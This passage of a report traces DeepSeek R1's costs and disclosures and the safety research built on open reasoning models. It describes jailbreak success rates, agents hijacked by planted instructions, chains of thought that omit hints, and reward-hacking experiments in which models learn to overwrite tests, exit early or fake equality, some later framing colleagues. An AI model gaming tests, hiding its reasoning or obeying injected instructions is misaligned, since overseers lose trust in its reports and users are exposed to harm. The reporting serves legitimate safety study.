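| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips. The model generated 512 answers for each of 10,400 updates, about 5.3 million in all, at roughly four cents per answer.

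The total for R1 does not include the cost of its base model, V3. Scientific American's subheading said the model cost about $300,000 to make, but the article also mentioned the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had spent on the base model. DeepSeek's own figure for V3 was $5.576 million, which brings the combined cost to about $5.9 million, with R1 accounting for 5%.

DeepSeek also left out its preparatory experiments on A100 chips with a model of about 30 billion parameters, which had convinced it to try the method at full size. The table has no entries for the failed work on process rewards and tree search, the six distilled models, the annotators or the researchers' salaries. The $294,000 is therefore what a team might pay to repeat the training if it already had V3, the data, working software and the right settings. Finding out why such a recipe works can cost more than running it. Khatri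 and colleagues' study of scaling used almost three times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's training, on faster chips.

### What outsiders had already worked out

By September, other teams had published their own solutions to several of the problems that DeepSeek's settings addressed.

| Setting | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Outside team | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rewarded increase in a token's probability | 11 times | DAPO, March 2025: 1.28 times | Same direction, very different size |
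| Lowest rewarded decrease | No effective limit | DAPO, March 2025: 0.8 times | Opposite choices |
| Batch | 512 questions, 16 answers each, 16 updates | DAPO, March 2025: the same | Exact |
| λ in PPO | 1.0 works much better than 0.95 | Open-Reasoner-Zero, March 2025: the same | Same values, different models |
| Reference model | Replaced every 400 updates | ProRL, May 2025: replaced from time to time | Same idea, different schedule |

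The DAPO team had also decided that the usual upper limit was too low, but it kept the lower limit, which DeepSeek's setting removed. Both runs worked, so the exact number probably matters less than avoiding the usual upper limit. The comparison is indirect, though, because the DAPO team was trying to match DeepSeek's run on Qwen2.5-32B, and the supplement's settings for that run still don't include the clip ratio.

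DeepSeek's result on PPO matches earlier published work more closely. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls the discount on distant rewards, with 1.0 meaning no discount. DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. With λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source code, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At 1.0 it came close. Hu and colleagues had published the same change to λ six months earlier. They preferred PPO, while DeepSeek still favoured GRPO because it needs less memory and tuning. DeepSeek did not date its experiment, so the order of publication does not show who found this first.

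The reference model is a weak example of rediscovery because *DeepSeekMath* had already described training in rounds, with a fresh copy of the current model as the reference for each one. Nvidia's ProRL developers could have read about the idea 15 months before they published their own version. DeepSeek had withheld only the schedule and the fact that it had used the method for R1.

DAPO's results give a rough upper limit on how much the omissions lowered performance. The team's changes raised its AIME score by 20 points. Two of those points came from clipping and nine from handling answers that hit the 20,480-token length limit. DeepSeek had allowed 32,768 tokens on the same base model, so its limit would have cut off fewer answers. The other nine points came from giving every token equal weight and discarding questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, and DeepSeek's newly disclosed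 settings contain nothing similar. A fuller paper in January might therefore have spared the team about half of what it had to work out, provided that DeepSeek's values had suited its run. It isn't known how much of the eight weeks that would have saved.

The omissions also made one result look better than it was. Hu and colleagues reported needing a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's run on Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek has now disclosed that each of its steps used 512 answers, so its 10,000 steps used about 5.1 million. Hu and colleagues used 9.8 million, almost twice as many, though their method may still have used less compute if the answers were shorter.

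### Questions that do not add up, and data still missing

The supplement gives the number of problems in each subject for the first time.

| Subject | Problems for reinforcement learning | Examples for SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | 395,285 |
| Code | 17,000 | 211,129 |
| Science | 22,000 | 10,124 |
| Logic | 15,000 | 10,395 |
| General requests | 66,000 | 177,812 |

R1-Zero trained only on the four reasoning subjects, which total 80,000 problems. Yet DeepSeek also reported 10,400 updates with 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions, and said this was 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a collection of 208,000 questions. With 80,000, the model would have made about four passes.

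DeepSeek mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems that may be additional to the 17,000 in the code row, but they would raise the total only to 88,000. Even adding the general requests, which R1-Zero did not use, would not account for the difference. The table may describe a later or filtered collection, or DeepSeek may have counted passes differently. DeepSeek does not explain the difference where it gives the figures. A team copying the recipe needs to know which figure is right, because a model trained on each problem four times has more opportunity to memorise answers.

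DeepSeek could settle this by publishing the problems. It has released descriptions and samples, but not the full datasets. Its account of the base model's data is also hard to check. In the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that assesses AI companies' disclosures, DeepSeek says it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements. The report also repeats its claim that V3's base model was trained only on web pages and e-books. Both can be true if those datasets were used for other models or later stages of training.

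The training code is still private too, but DeepSeek did describe how the software works, which Lambert had hoped for in January. One part writes the answers, a second runs any neural models needed for scoring, a third checks answers by fixed rules, and a fourth updates the model. The rule checks run while other parts are working, and the software moves idle models out of the chips' memory. This description is enough to guide an experienced engineering team, but a university group would still have to write the software or adapt someone else's.

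### Safety tests

DeepSeek had published no safety scores in January. For the Nature paper, it wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, on subjects from discrimination to crime, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
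| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

DeepSeek's filter checks conversations for suspicious keywords and sends the ones it flags to V3 for review. The company runs it on its own service, but people who download R1 get only the weights and have to build their own filter. DeepSeek recommended that they do so and published the instructions it gives V3. The scores for GPT-4o and o1 include whatever filters OpenAI uses, so they are not a fair comparison with R1 alone. The fairer comparison, with V3, suggests that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than V3, a chat model built on the same base.

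### What the referees could check

Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Nature's reporter that it is very hard to evaluate the risks of such systems unless companies routinely share much of this process. The jailbreak results support him, because outsiders could have run similar tests on R1's weights from the day of their release, but only DeepSeek could report how its own service performed with and without the filter.

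Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, is a computer scientist who had guessed at a method much like R1-Zero's before DeepSeek published it. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* (2025), he said that the company "basically showed its hand", which allows others to verify and improve its algorithms. He thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models. Because the training rewards a whole response when its answer is correct, including any dead ends, he found it strange to assume that R1-Zero had learned a sound process. Users may still assume this when they see the right answer beneath a plausible chain of thought.

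Kambhampati also argued that a fixed test cannot show whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it. DeepSeek had tried to rule out memory by deleting training text that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. But DeepSeek acknowledged that the method misses paraphrases, and that tests released before 2024 may therefore be contaminated. The referees could get DeepSeek to explain how it had prepared its data, but readers still cannot check what was in it.

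## 2025 and 2026: safety research done on open reasoning models

Safety researchers were especially interested in reasoning models, because a readable chain of thought might show why a model gave a particular answer. OpenAI had hidden most of o1's reasoning, but anyone could read R1's. Outsiders could also use DeepSeek's weights to study what happens inside a reasoning model. With its recipe, they could train their own models and watch bad behaviour develop. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, lists o1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 as comparable models and notes that R1 was the only one whose implementation details were public.

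### Whether a model mentions a planted hint

A chain of thought is a poor guide to a model's behaviour if it leaves out what actually influenced the answer. Researchers can test for this by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably made the difference, and an honest chain of thought would say so. The result of the test is

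acknowledgement rate = chains of thought that acknowledge the hint / answers that the hint changed

If a hint changes 30 answers out of 100, and 12 of the 30 corresponding chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the rate is 40%, because the 70 unchanged answers are excluded.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave this test to R1 and to their company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. Some hints applied social pressure, such as an expert's opinion or a claim that the model had given the same answer before. Others offered a shortcut, such as the answer in the question's metadata or grading code. Claude acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%, so both models usually left out something that had changed their answer. R1's higher rate doesn't show that it is more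 honest in general, because the hints may have swayed the two models on different questions.

Chen and colleagues also examined whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to acknowledge using hints. Rewarding correct answers raised the rate a little and then stopped helping. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

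An earlier test was more favorable to R1. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared it with DeepSeek's chat model, V3. When a professor's opinion changed the model's answer, R1 acknowledged this 59% of the time and V3 only 7%. Because the two models share a base, the difference must come from their later training. Chua and Evans also compared two of Google's Gemini models in this way, but could only suspect that they shared a base because Google had published nothing about it.

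R1's rate varied a lot with the kind of hint. It was 25% when a black square marked the suggested option, 6% when the researchers had inserted a wrong answer as the model's own earlier reply, and close to zero when the user objected and asked whether the model was sure.

Chua and Evans suggested that R1 did better than chat models because its training mostly rewarded correct final answers, so nothing discouraged it from mentioning the hint. Chat models usually learn from a reward model that judges the whole response. When the researchers had GPT-4o act as a reward model, it preferred responses that didn't mention the hint. This evidence is indirect, and the explanation is complicated by DeepSeek's last training stage for R1, which scored the chain of thought for harmlessness. R1-Zero would be a cleaner test because its rewards came only from fixed rules.

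Young later ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, or 94.8% under a second way of judging the responses. Young attributed the difference between 74.8% and Anthropic's 39% to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible changes to the hosting service's copy of R1. Researchers can rule out the last of these by running the weights on their own machines.

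A single rate therefore means little, and comparisons within one study are more reliable. Young found that a model's size hardly predicted its rate. Two models with 32 billion parameters, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 Think and Alibaba's QwQ, had rates of 81.0% and 56.3%.

Young's results also suggest that when a company hides the chain of thought, users lose information that the final answer often leaves out. In a rough keyword search, the 12 models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

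These tests needed only a readable chain of thought, which models other than R1 also had. Chua and Evans also tested QwQ and a Gemini model, so some of this research would have gone ahead without DeepSeek. With R1, they had a stronger open model and knew how it was related to a chat model.

### Which sentences decide the answer

To find out how a chain of thought leads to an answer, researchers have to go beyond the finished text and either make the model continue from an altered solution or read and change the numbers inside the network.

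In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did both with DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They chose 10 hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which makes 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. To answer correctly, the model has to reject 20 at some point.

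To find such turning points, Bogdan and colleagues went through each solution sentence by sentence. They removed the sentence, had the model write the rest of the solution 100 times, and kept the attempts in which it replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. They then compared the final answers with those from 100 attempts that kept the original sentence. The sentence's importance is

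importance = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

where q(a) is the share of attempts that end in answer a with the sentence in place, p(a) is the share with a different sentence, and the sum runs over all the answers. A sentence that makes no difference has an importance of 0. Suppose the model reaches 19 in 80% of attempts with the sentence and 30% without it, and reaches 20 in the rest. The importance is then 0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.2), or about 0.58.

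Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked mattered most. Calculations mattered less, because earlier sentences had often already determined them. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, had made calculations look most important. The newer result is more useful for checking a model's reasoning, because it shows where the model could have reasoned differently.

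The researchers also studied attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier text to use. Some heads focused on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks, and disabling those heads lowered accuracy more than disabling other heads chosen at random. But agreement between the methods was modest, with correlations of about 0.2, and the main results come from 20 solutions by one model.

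*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) tried to explain how R1 reasons by studying two small models as convenient substitutes, the same distilled Qwen model and a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, give a reason to be careful with that substitute. They compared nine reasoning models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with their base models. Four were DeepSeek's distilled models, and four were Open-Reasoner-Zero models, trained by reinforcement learning alone. The ninth was QwQ, whose training combined distillation and reinforcement learning.

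For each reasoning model, they had a program sort its sentences into between 5 and 15 types of behaviour, such as checking a result or going back. They then looked for a steering vector for each type, a set of numbers that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its internal activity. Finally, they let the base model solve problems by itself. Whenever it and the reasoning model disagreed about the next token, the program identified which behaviour the reasoning model was about to use and applied the matching vector to the base model. They measured success as

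share of the gap recovered = (steered base model − base model) / (reasoning model − base model)

If the base model scores 40%, the reasoning model 80% and the steered base model 70%, steering has recovered 75% of the gap.

Steering recovered about 76% of the gap on average for the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, although it changed only 5% to 12% of the tokens. It recovered 11% for the distilled models and about 20% for QwQ. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours its base model already has, while distillation adds new ones. This agrees with Yue, Chen and colleagues' finding that a distilled model could solve problems that its base model could not.

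The base models still relied on the reasoning model to determine when to steer them and in which direction. The low figure for distilled models could also mean that the method works poorly on them. But if the conclusion is right, researchers may learn little about a model like R1-Zero by studying distilled Qwen. Venhoff and colleagues could make this comparison only because an outside team had already used DeepSeek's approach to train a family of models and published the weights.

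### Training models that learn to cheat

Researchers can tell from a finished model that it cheats, but not how it learned to. DeepSeek had published one example of reward hacking from R1's training, and the recipe let outsiders produce others under controlled conditions. They mostly used programming problems, where code can pass flawed tests without solving the problem.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes two such experiments on the small model Qwen3-4B. In one, the model could overwrite the tests for its own code. In the other, which used medical conversations, part of the reward was for flattering the user. Before this training, the model almost never overwrote the tests, but after 200 GRPO updates it did so on about 79% of new problems. The work cost $7,909 in computing, according to *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, a page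 on the research-funding site Manifund. Another researcher commented on that page that the published code replicates.

EleutherAI, an open research group, had much more trouble getting models to exploit flawed tests. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of flaw in the tests. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. This may be because the flaws were more varied than in the Qwen3-4B experiment, where a single trick worked every time.

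The group then tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested the models on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B were about equally able to find them, at about 35% each. Without that request, GPT-OSS cheated much more often than Qwen, in about 25% of cases compared with fewer than 5%.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, got more consistent results. (Yuepeng Hu of Duke University, who did the work at Meta, is not the Hu who led Open-Reasoner-Zero.) They trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two from the Qwen family and one each from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families. Training consisted of 500 GRPO updates on 1,461 hard programming problems.

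The test program had three known flaws. Code could end the program early and report success, return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, or add a settings file that turns failures into passes. The researchers counted a case as cheating only if the code contained one of these tricks, passed under the flawed program, and failed when a stricter program ran it on the same test inputs.

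In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the tricks. In the other, the models were trained on synthetic documents about the testing software before reinforcement learning began. All four models learned to cheat in both versions. When the prompt forbade cheating, they started later and cheated less often.

### Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's misalignment result

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues took their design from a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's real programming environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The result would mean that a carelessly written test program could damage a model's behaviour far beyond programming.

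Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, wanted to know whether this holds for other models. They worked at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, but had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's later training and environments. They called this lack of access an obstacle to follow-up research and rebuilt the experiment from publicly available parts.

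The team trained four models with DAPO's modified version of GRPO, building on an open-source training library. Two were versions of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute had published copies of Olmo 3 from every stage of training, so the team could add documents about cheating before the model learned to follow instructions, as Anthropic had done. The other two were GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, which OpenAI had released only in finished form.

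The team first trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described three tricks for passing tests. It then trained the Olmo models on 100,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. Finally, it trained the models with reinforcement learning on programming problems with flawed tests. A second version of the experiment left out the documents and instead described the tricks in the prompt and told the model not to use them. Afterwards, the team gave the models six tests of misaligned behaviour, including tests of whether a model would disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

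Both Olmo models learned to cheat after reading the documents, but neither GPT-OSS model did. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks. The table shows how often the Olmo models that had read the documents then gave misaligned responses.

| Model | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
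| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the misalignment came from one test, framing a colleague, which accounted for almost 11 of the 12.8 points in the first run. Cheating was not the only possible cause. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on the same problems without the flaws also became slightly more misaligned, though the increase for the 32-billion-parameter model was clearer. The documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had found no such effect.

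The team also tested a remedy from Anthropic's study called inoculation prompting. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to treat cheating as disobedience. In the institute's experiments, models trained this way were the most misaligned on two of the tests, which seems to contradict Anthropic's findings. But in reply to a reader, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the rates were too low and uncertain to show much.

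Other outsiders have trained GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a wider range of flawed programming tasks, without planted documents. Those models cheated often but showed almost no misalignment elsewhere.

So outsiders have reproduced the cheating reliably but the broader misalignment only in part. They can't easily tell why, because their experiments differ from Anthropic's in the model, the environments, the rest of the training and how misalignment is measured. Golechha and colleagues found that Anthropic's tests worked well for Claude but sometimes counted gibberish or confusion from smaller models as misaligned. They wrote stricter grading rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

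Anthropic's related finding, that models can exploit hints without mentioning them in their chains of thought, has held up better outside the laboratories. In both the Meta and the institute experiments, models sometimes left their cheating out of their chains of thought.

Anthropic published enough for others to copy the design, including its prompts and a tool for writing synthetic documents. In a separate case earlier in 2025, it asked four teams to investigate a private model that it had trained to exploit the biases of reward models while concealing this aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later published an open copy of that model and its data on Anthropic's research blog, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Without access to Claude, outsiders can use this copy to test methods for finding hidden aims.

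### What small open models can and can't show

The small open models used in this research may not behave like the most capable ones. The results give this concern some support, since even open models differ widely from one another. The Qwen and GPT-OSS families responded differently to the same examples of cheating, and Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found that different models settled on different tricks. Golechha and colleagues add that the dangerous models they care about may not exist yet, so nobody can check how closely a small model resembles them.

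Small models can also make a problem look less serious than it is. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues tested whether cheating spreads when one model is shown another's code. They gave various models up to ten programs written for other problems by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat. These programs had passed the flawed tests. The table shows how often each model then cheated in its own code.

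| Model that saw the code | With 3 examples | With 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A study limited to models with 7 or 14 billion parameters would have found almost nothing. Copying the trick takes some skill, but size alone doesn't determine which models copy it, because a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters did and a Llama model with 70 billion did not. GPT-5.5 has the skill but hardly ever copied the trick, so training matters as well as ability. The experiment also shows that outsiders can learn about closed models by training a small model to misbehave and seeing how the closed ones react.

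The best argument for small models is that researchers can repeat their training with one part left out. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained one version of the cheating model without the documents and another without reinforcement learning. Code from either version caused almost no cheating in other models, so the effect depended on combining the two. Golechha and colleagues could also compare models trained with and without flawed tests. Researchers outside Anthropic can't make such comparisons with Claude, because they can question it but can't repeat its training.

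Such experiments can show that a kind of training can cause a behaviour and which parts of that training matter, but not how often the behaviour occurs in Claude or GPT. They also leave open whether the weaker results on emergent misalignment come from smaller models, simpler environments or something particular to Claude's training. Anthropic could narrow this down by training Olmo 3 in its own environments and publishing the result, without releasing Claude or the environments.

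## 2025 and 2026: the price of the release, and what is still kept secret

DeepSeek released R1 with weak safeguards, and it could not recall the model once people had downloaded it. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the release, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1 on 50 common jailbreak prompts. R1 gave a harmful answer every time (Fortune, 2025), while o1-preview did so 26% of the time. Fifty prompts is a small sample, but a model that blocked even one in ten such prompts would almost certainly have blocked at least one of them.

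### What the safety tests found

In DeepSeek's own test, which used 2,232 jailbreak templates, R1 did almost as badly, answering unsafely 86% of the time without the company's filter. The missing filter can't be the whole explanation, though *DeepSeek-R1* attributes open models' trouble with jailbreaks to people running them on their own machines without one. Qwen2.5-72B, another open model, answered unsafely only 30% of the time, and Anthropic's closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26%. Those two figures may include the effect of filters, but V3's rate was only 36% without one.

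Some of the harmful material appeared only in R1's chain of thought. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, R1 without its filter scored 35% for safety when the graders read everything and 58% when they read only the final answer. V3 scored 67%. So the readable reasoning that safety researchers valued also gave users harmful material that a company that hid the chain of thought would have kept from them. DeepSeek found that R1 did especially badly on requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model gave dangerous instructions.

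The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST, tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones in 2025. The most secure of the three was R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives R1-0528's results under a common jailbreak, and the table compares them with the earlier tests.

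| Tester | DeepSeek model | Harmful answers under jailbreak | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, January 2025 | R1 | 100% | o1-preview: 26% |
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | R1 without filter | 86% | Qwen2.5-72B: 30% |
| CAISI, September 2025 | R1-0528 | 94% | American models: 8% |

CAISI's announcement was openly political. In it, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But DeepSeek, which had an incentive to report a low figure for R1, reported one nearly as high as CAISI's.

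According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service, so DeepSeek's filter did not affect the results. The American models, which included OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, complied with 5% to 12% of the harmful requests. If the range covers GPT-OSS, a company can publish weights that resist common jailbreaks, and DeepSeek could have done more before it released R1.

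CAISI also found a danger to R1's users. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with other software, such as a browser or an email program, and an attacker can plant instructions in a page or message that it reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so the weakness may have reached many products.

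### Harm from the weights and harm from the recipe

All these failures require R1 itself, since DeepSeek's paper alone gives a person no model to jailbreak. Having the weights also makes further fine-tuning possible, which is worse than a jailbreak. DeepSeek acknowledged that it could remove a public model's protections. Someone could fine-tune R1 on harmful requests with full answers until it no longer refuses, and DeepSeek could neither see this happening on a private machine nor reverse it. DeepSeek also conceded that R1's better reasoning could make a dangerous plan more workable.

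Built-in safeguards therefore protect mainly against casual misuse and careless developers. When someone is willing to fine-tune the model, the risk depends mainly on how capable it is. In July 2026, Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argued that Chinese open models did not yet seem capable of much damage, that later ones might be, and that a ban would be impossible to enforce.

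CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched that month, and the results show how the danger has grown since R1. One part of the test used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32% on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with 76% for the leading American models. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so on 20 of the 41.

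K3 did better in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with either kind of task. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The companies that run those models can keep the safeguards on for the public, but Moonshot cannot enforce safeguards on copies of K3. Publishing the weights of a model as capable as the best American ones would be a much bigger risk than publishing R1 was.

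Open weights can also help defenders. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face used open-weight models in July 2026 to fight off an attack by OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek's recipe is of little use to a lone criminal, who has neither a strong base model nor the chips to train it. Companies and governments have both, and they can use the recipe to train reasoning models with whatever safeguards they choose, or none. This includes companies that would never have trusted R1 itself.

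The recipe might also make models easier to jailbreak. R1 and V3 share a base model, so the difference between 86% and 36% must come from their later training, even though R1's training included a safety reward model built from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek gave no jailbreak scores for R1-Zero or the intermediate versions of R1, so we can't tell from its tests which stage caused the difference. If reinforcement learning on mathematics and code weakens a model's refusals, every company that adopted the recipe would have to fix the same problem. A team could test this by running the jailbreaks on an open model after each stage of training.

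### Who built on DeepSeek's work

The French company Mistral used the method for Magistral, which it released in June 2025. It trained its own chat model with GRPO, making several of the changes that the DAPO team had published in March. Mistral removed the penalty for drifting from a reference model, raised the upper clipping limit, and dropped questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. It reported that it had trained the larger version of Magistral without any other company's reasoning examples, and that this version's score on AIME 2024 had risen from 27% to 74%. Most university replications had relied on Qwen, so Magistral is useful evidence that the recipe works on a large model from a different family.

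Moonshot, which already had its own reinforcement learning method, borrowed from V3 instead. Its Kimi K2, from July 2025, has a design close to V3's, with the same kind of latent attention and a similar mixture of experts. Moonshot increased the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the attention heads to 64. Because it started from V3's published design, it could focus its experiments on improvements.

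Others built on finished models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* mentions that the American company Cursor made its own coding model by fine-tuning a Chinese open-weight model, which made it much cheaper than what OpenAI and Anthropic offer. Amodei had predicted that American companies would adopt ideas from DeepSeek's papers. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic did, because neither publishes enough for them to recognise a borrowed method.

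This borrowing had a downside for DeepSeek, which had helped a direct competitor, Moonshot, with its architecture and received no payment for it. In July 2026, 18 months after R1, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, expected it to be the strongest open model in raw capability once Moonshot released the weights. K3's size probably matters more than anything Moonshot learned from DeepSeek, since it has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3.

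DeepSeek's launch also briefly wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American technology companies, according to NDTV. That loss measures how much investors had been paying for the lead they expected those companies to have, not harm to the public, who gained a cheaper alternative.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If the release had given away America's advantage, open models should have caught up with closed ones. Researchers measure the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current level. They disagree about how long the lag is and whether it is growing.

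CAISI's method is the most fully explained. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes how it treats models as students and test questions as exam questions. It assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of the task. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then converted capability to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.

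DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, scored 800 on this scale. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with models that were only two months old. CAISI did not suspect false reporting, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on a set of graduate-level science questions. CAISI's own comparison used different tests, which it had committed to before seeing the results. Some of them were private, so developers could not have trained on those questions. It is much easier for a company to look close to the frontier on tests that everyone has seen.

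| Estimate by | Period | Lag | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | To October 2025 | About 3 months | Open models' general capability |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | About 4 months | Open models' general capability |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | Open models on cyber tasks |
| AISI | 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Open models on cyber tasks |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months | Chinese models on five subjects |
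| thezvi | July 2026 | Probably 6 months | Kimi K3, by personal judgement |

AISI's estimates suggest that the gap has narrowed, while Epoch AI's estimates of it have grown slightly. According to The Decoder, CAISI's chart shows Chinese models falling further behind, but an index from the independent company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. The Decoder also suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. The differences are small enough that they could come from the choice of tests and models. None of the estimates shows open models overtaking closed ones or falling years behind.

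A roughly steady gap is compatible with opposite accounts of what DeepSeek's release did. The lag depends on how far behind open models are and how fast the frontier is moving:

lag in years = open models' shortfall in points / frontier's gain in points per year

Suppose the frontier gains 12 points a year and open models are four points behind, a lag of four months. If the release changed nothing, the lag stays at four months. But if closed companies adopted DeepSeek's efficient methods too, the frontier might gain 18 points a year. Open models could then be six points behind, and the lag would still be four months, even though everyone was moving faster. thezvi made a similar point about K3 when he wrote that the lag was fewer months than before but "the months are denser now".

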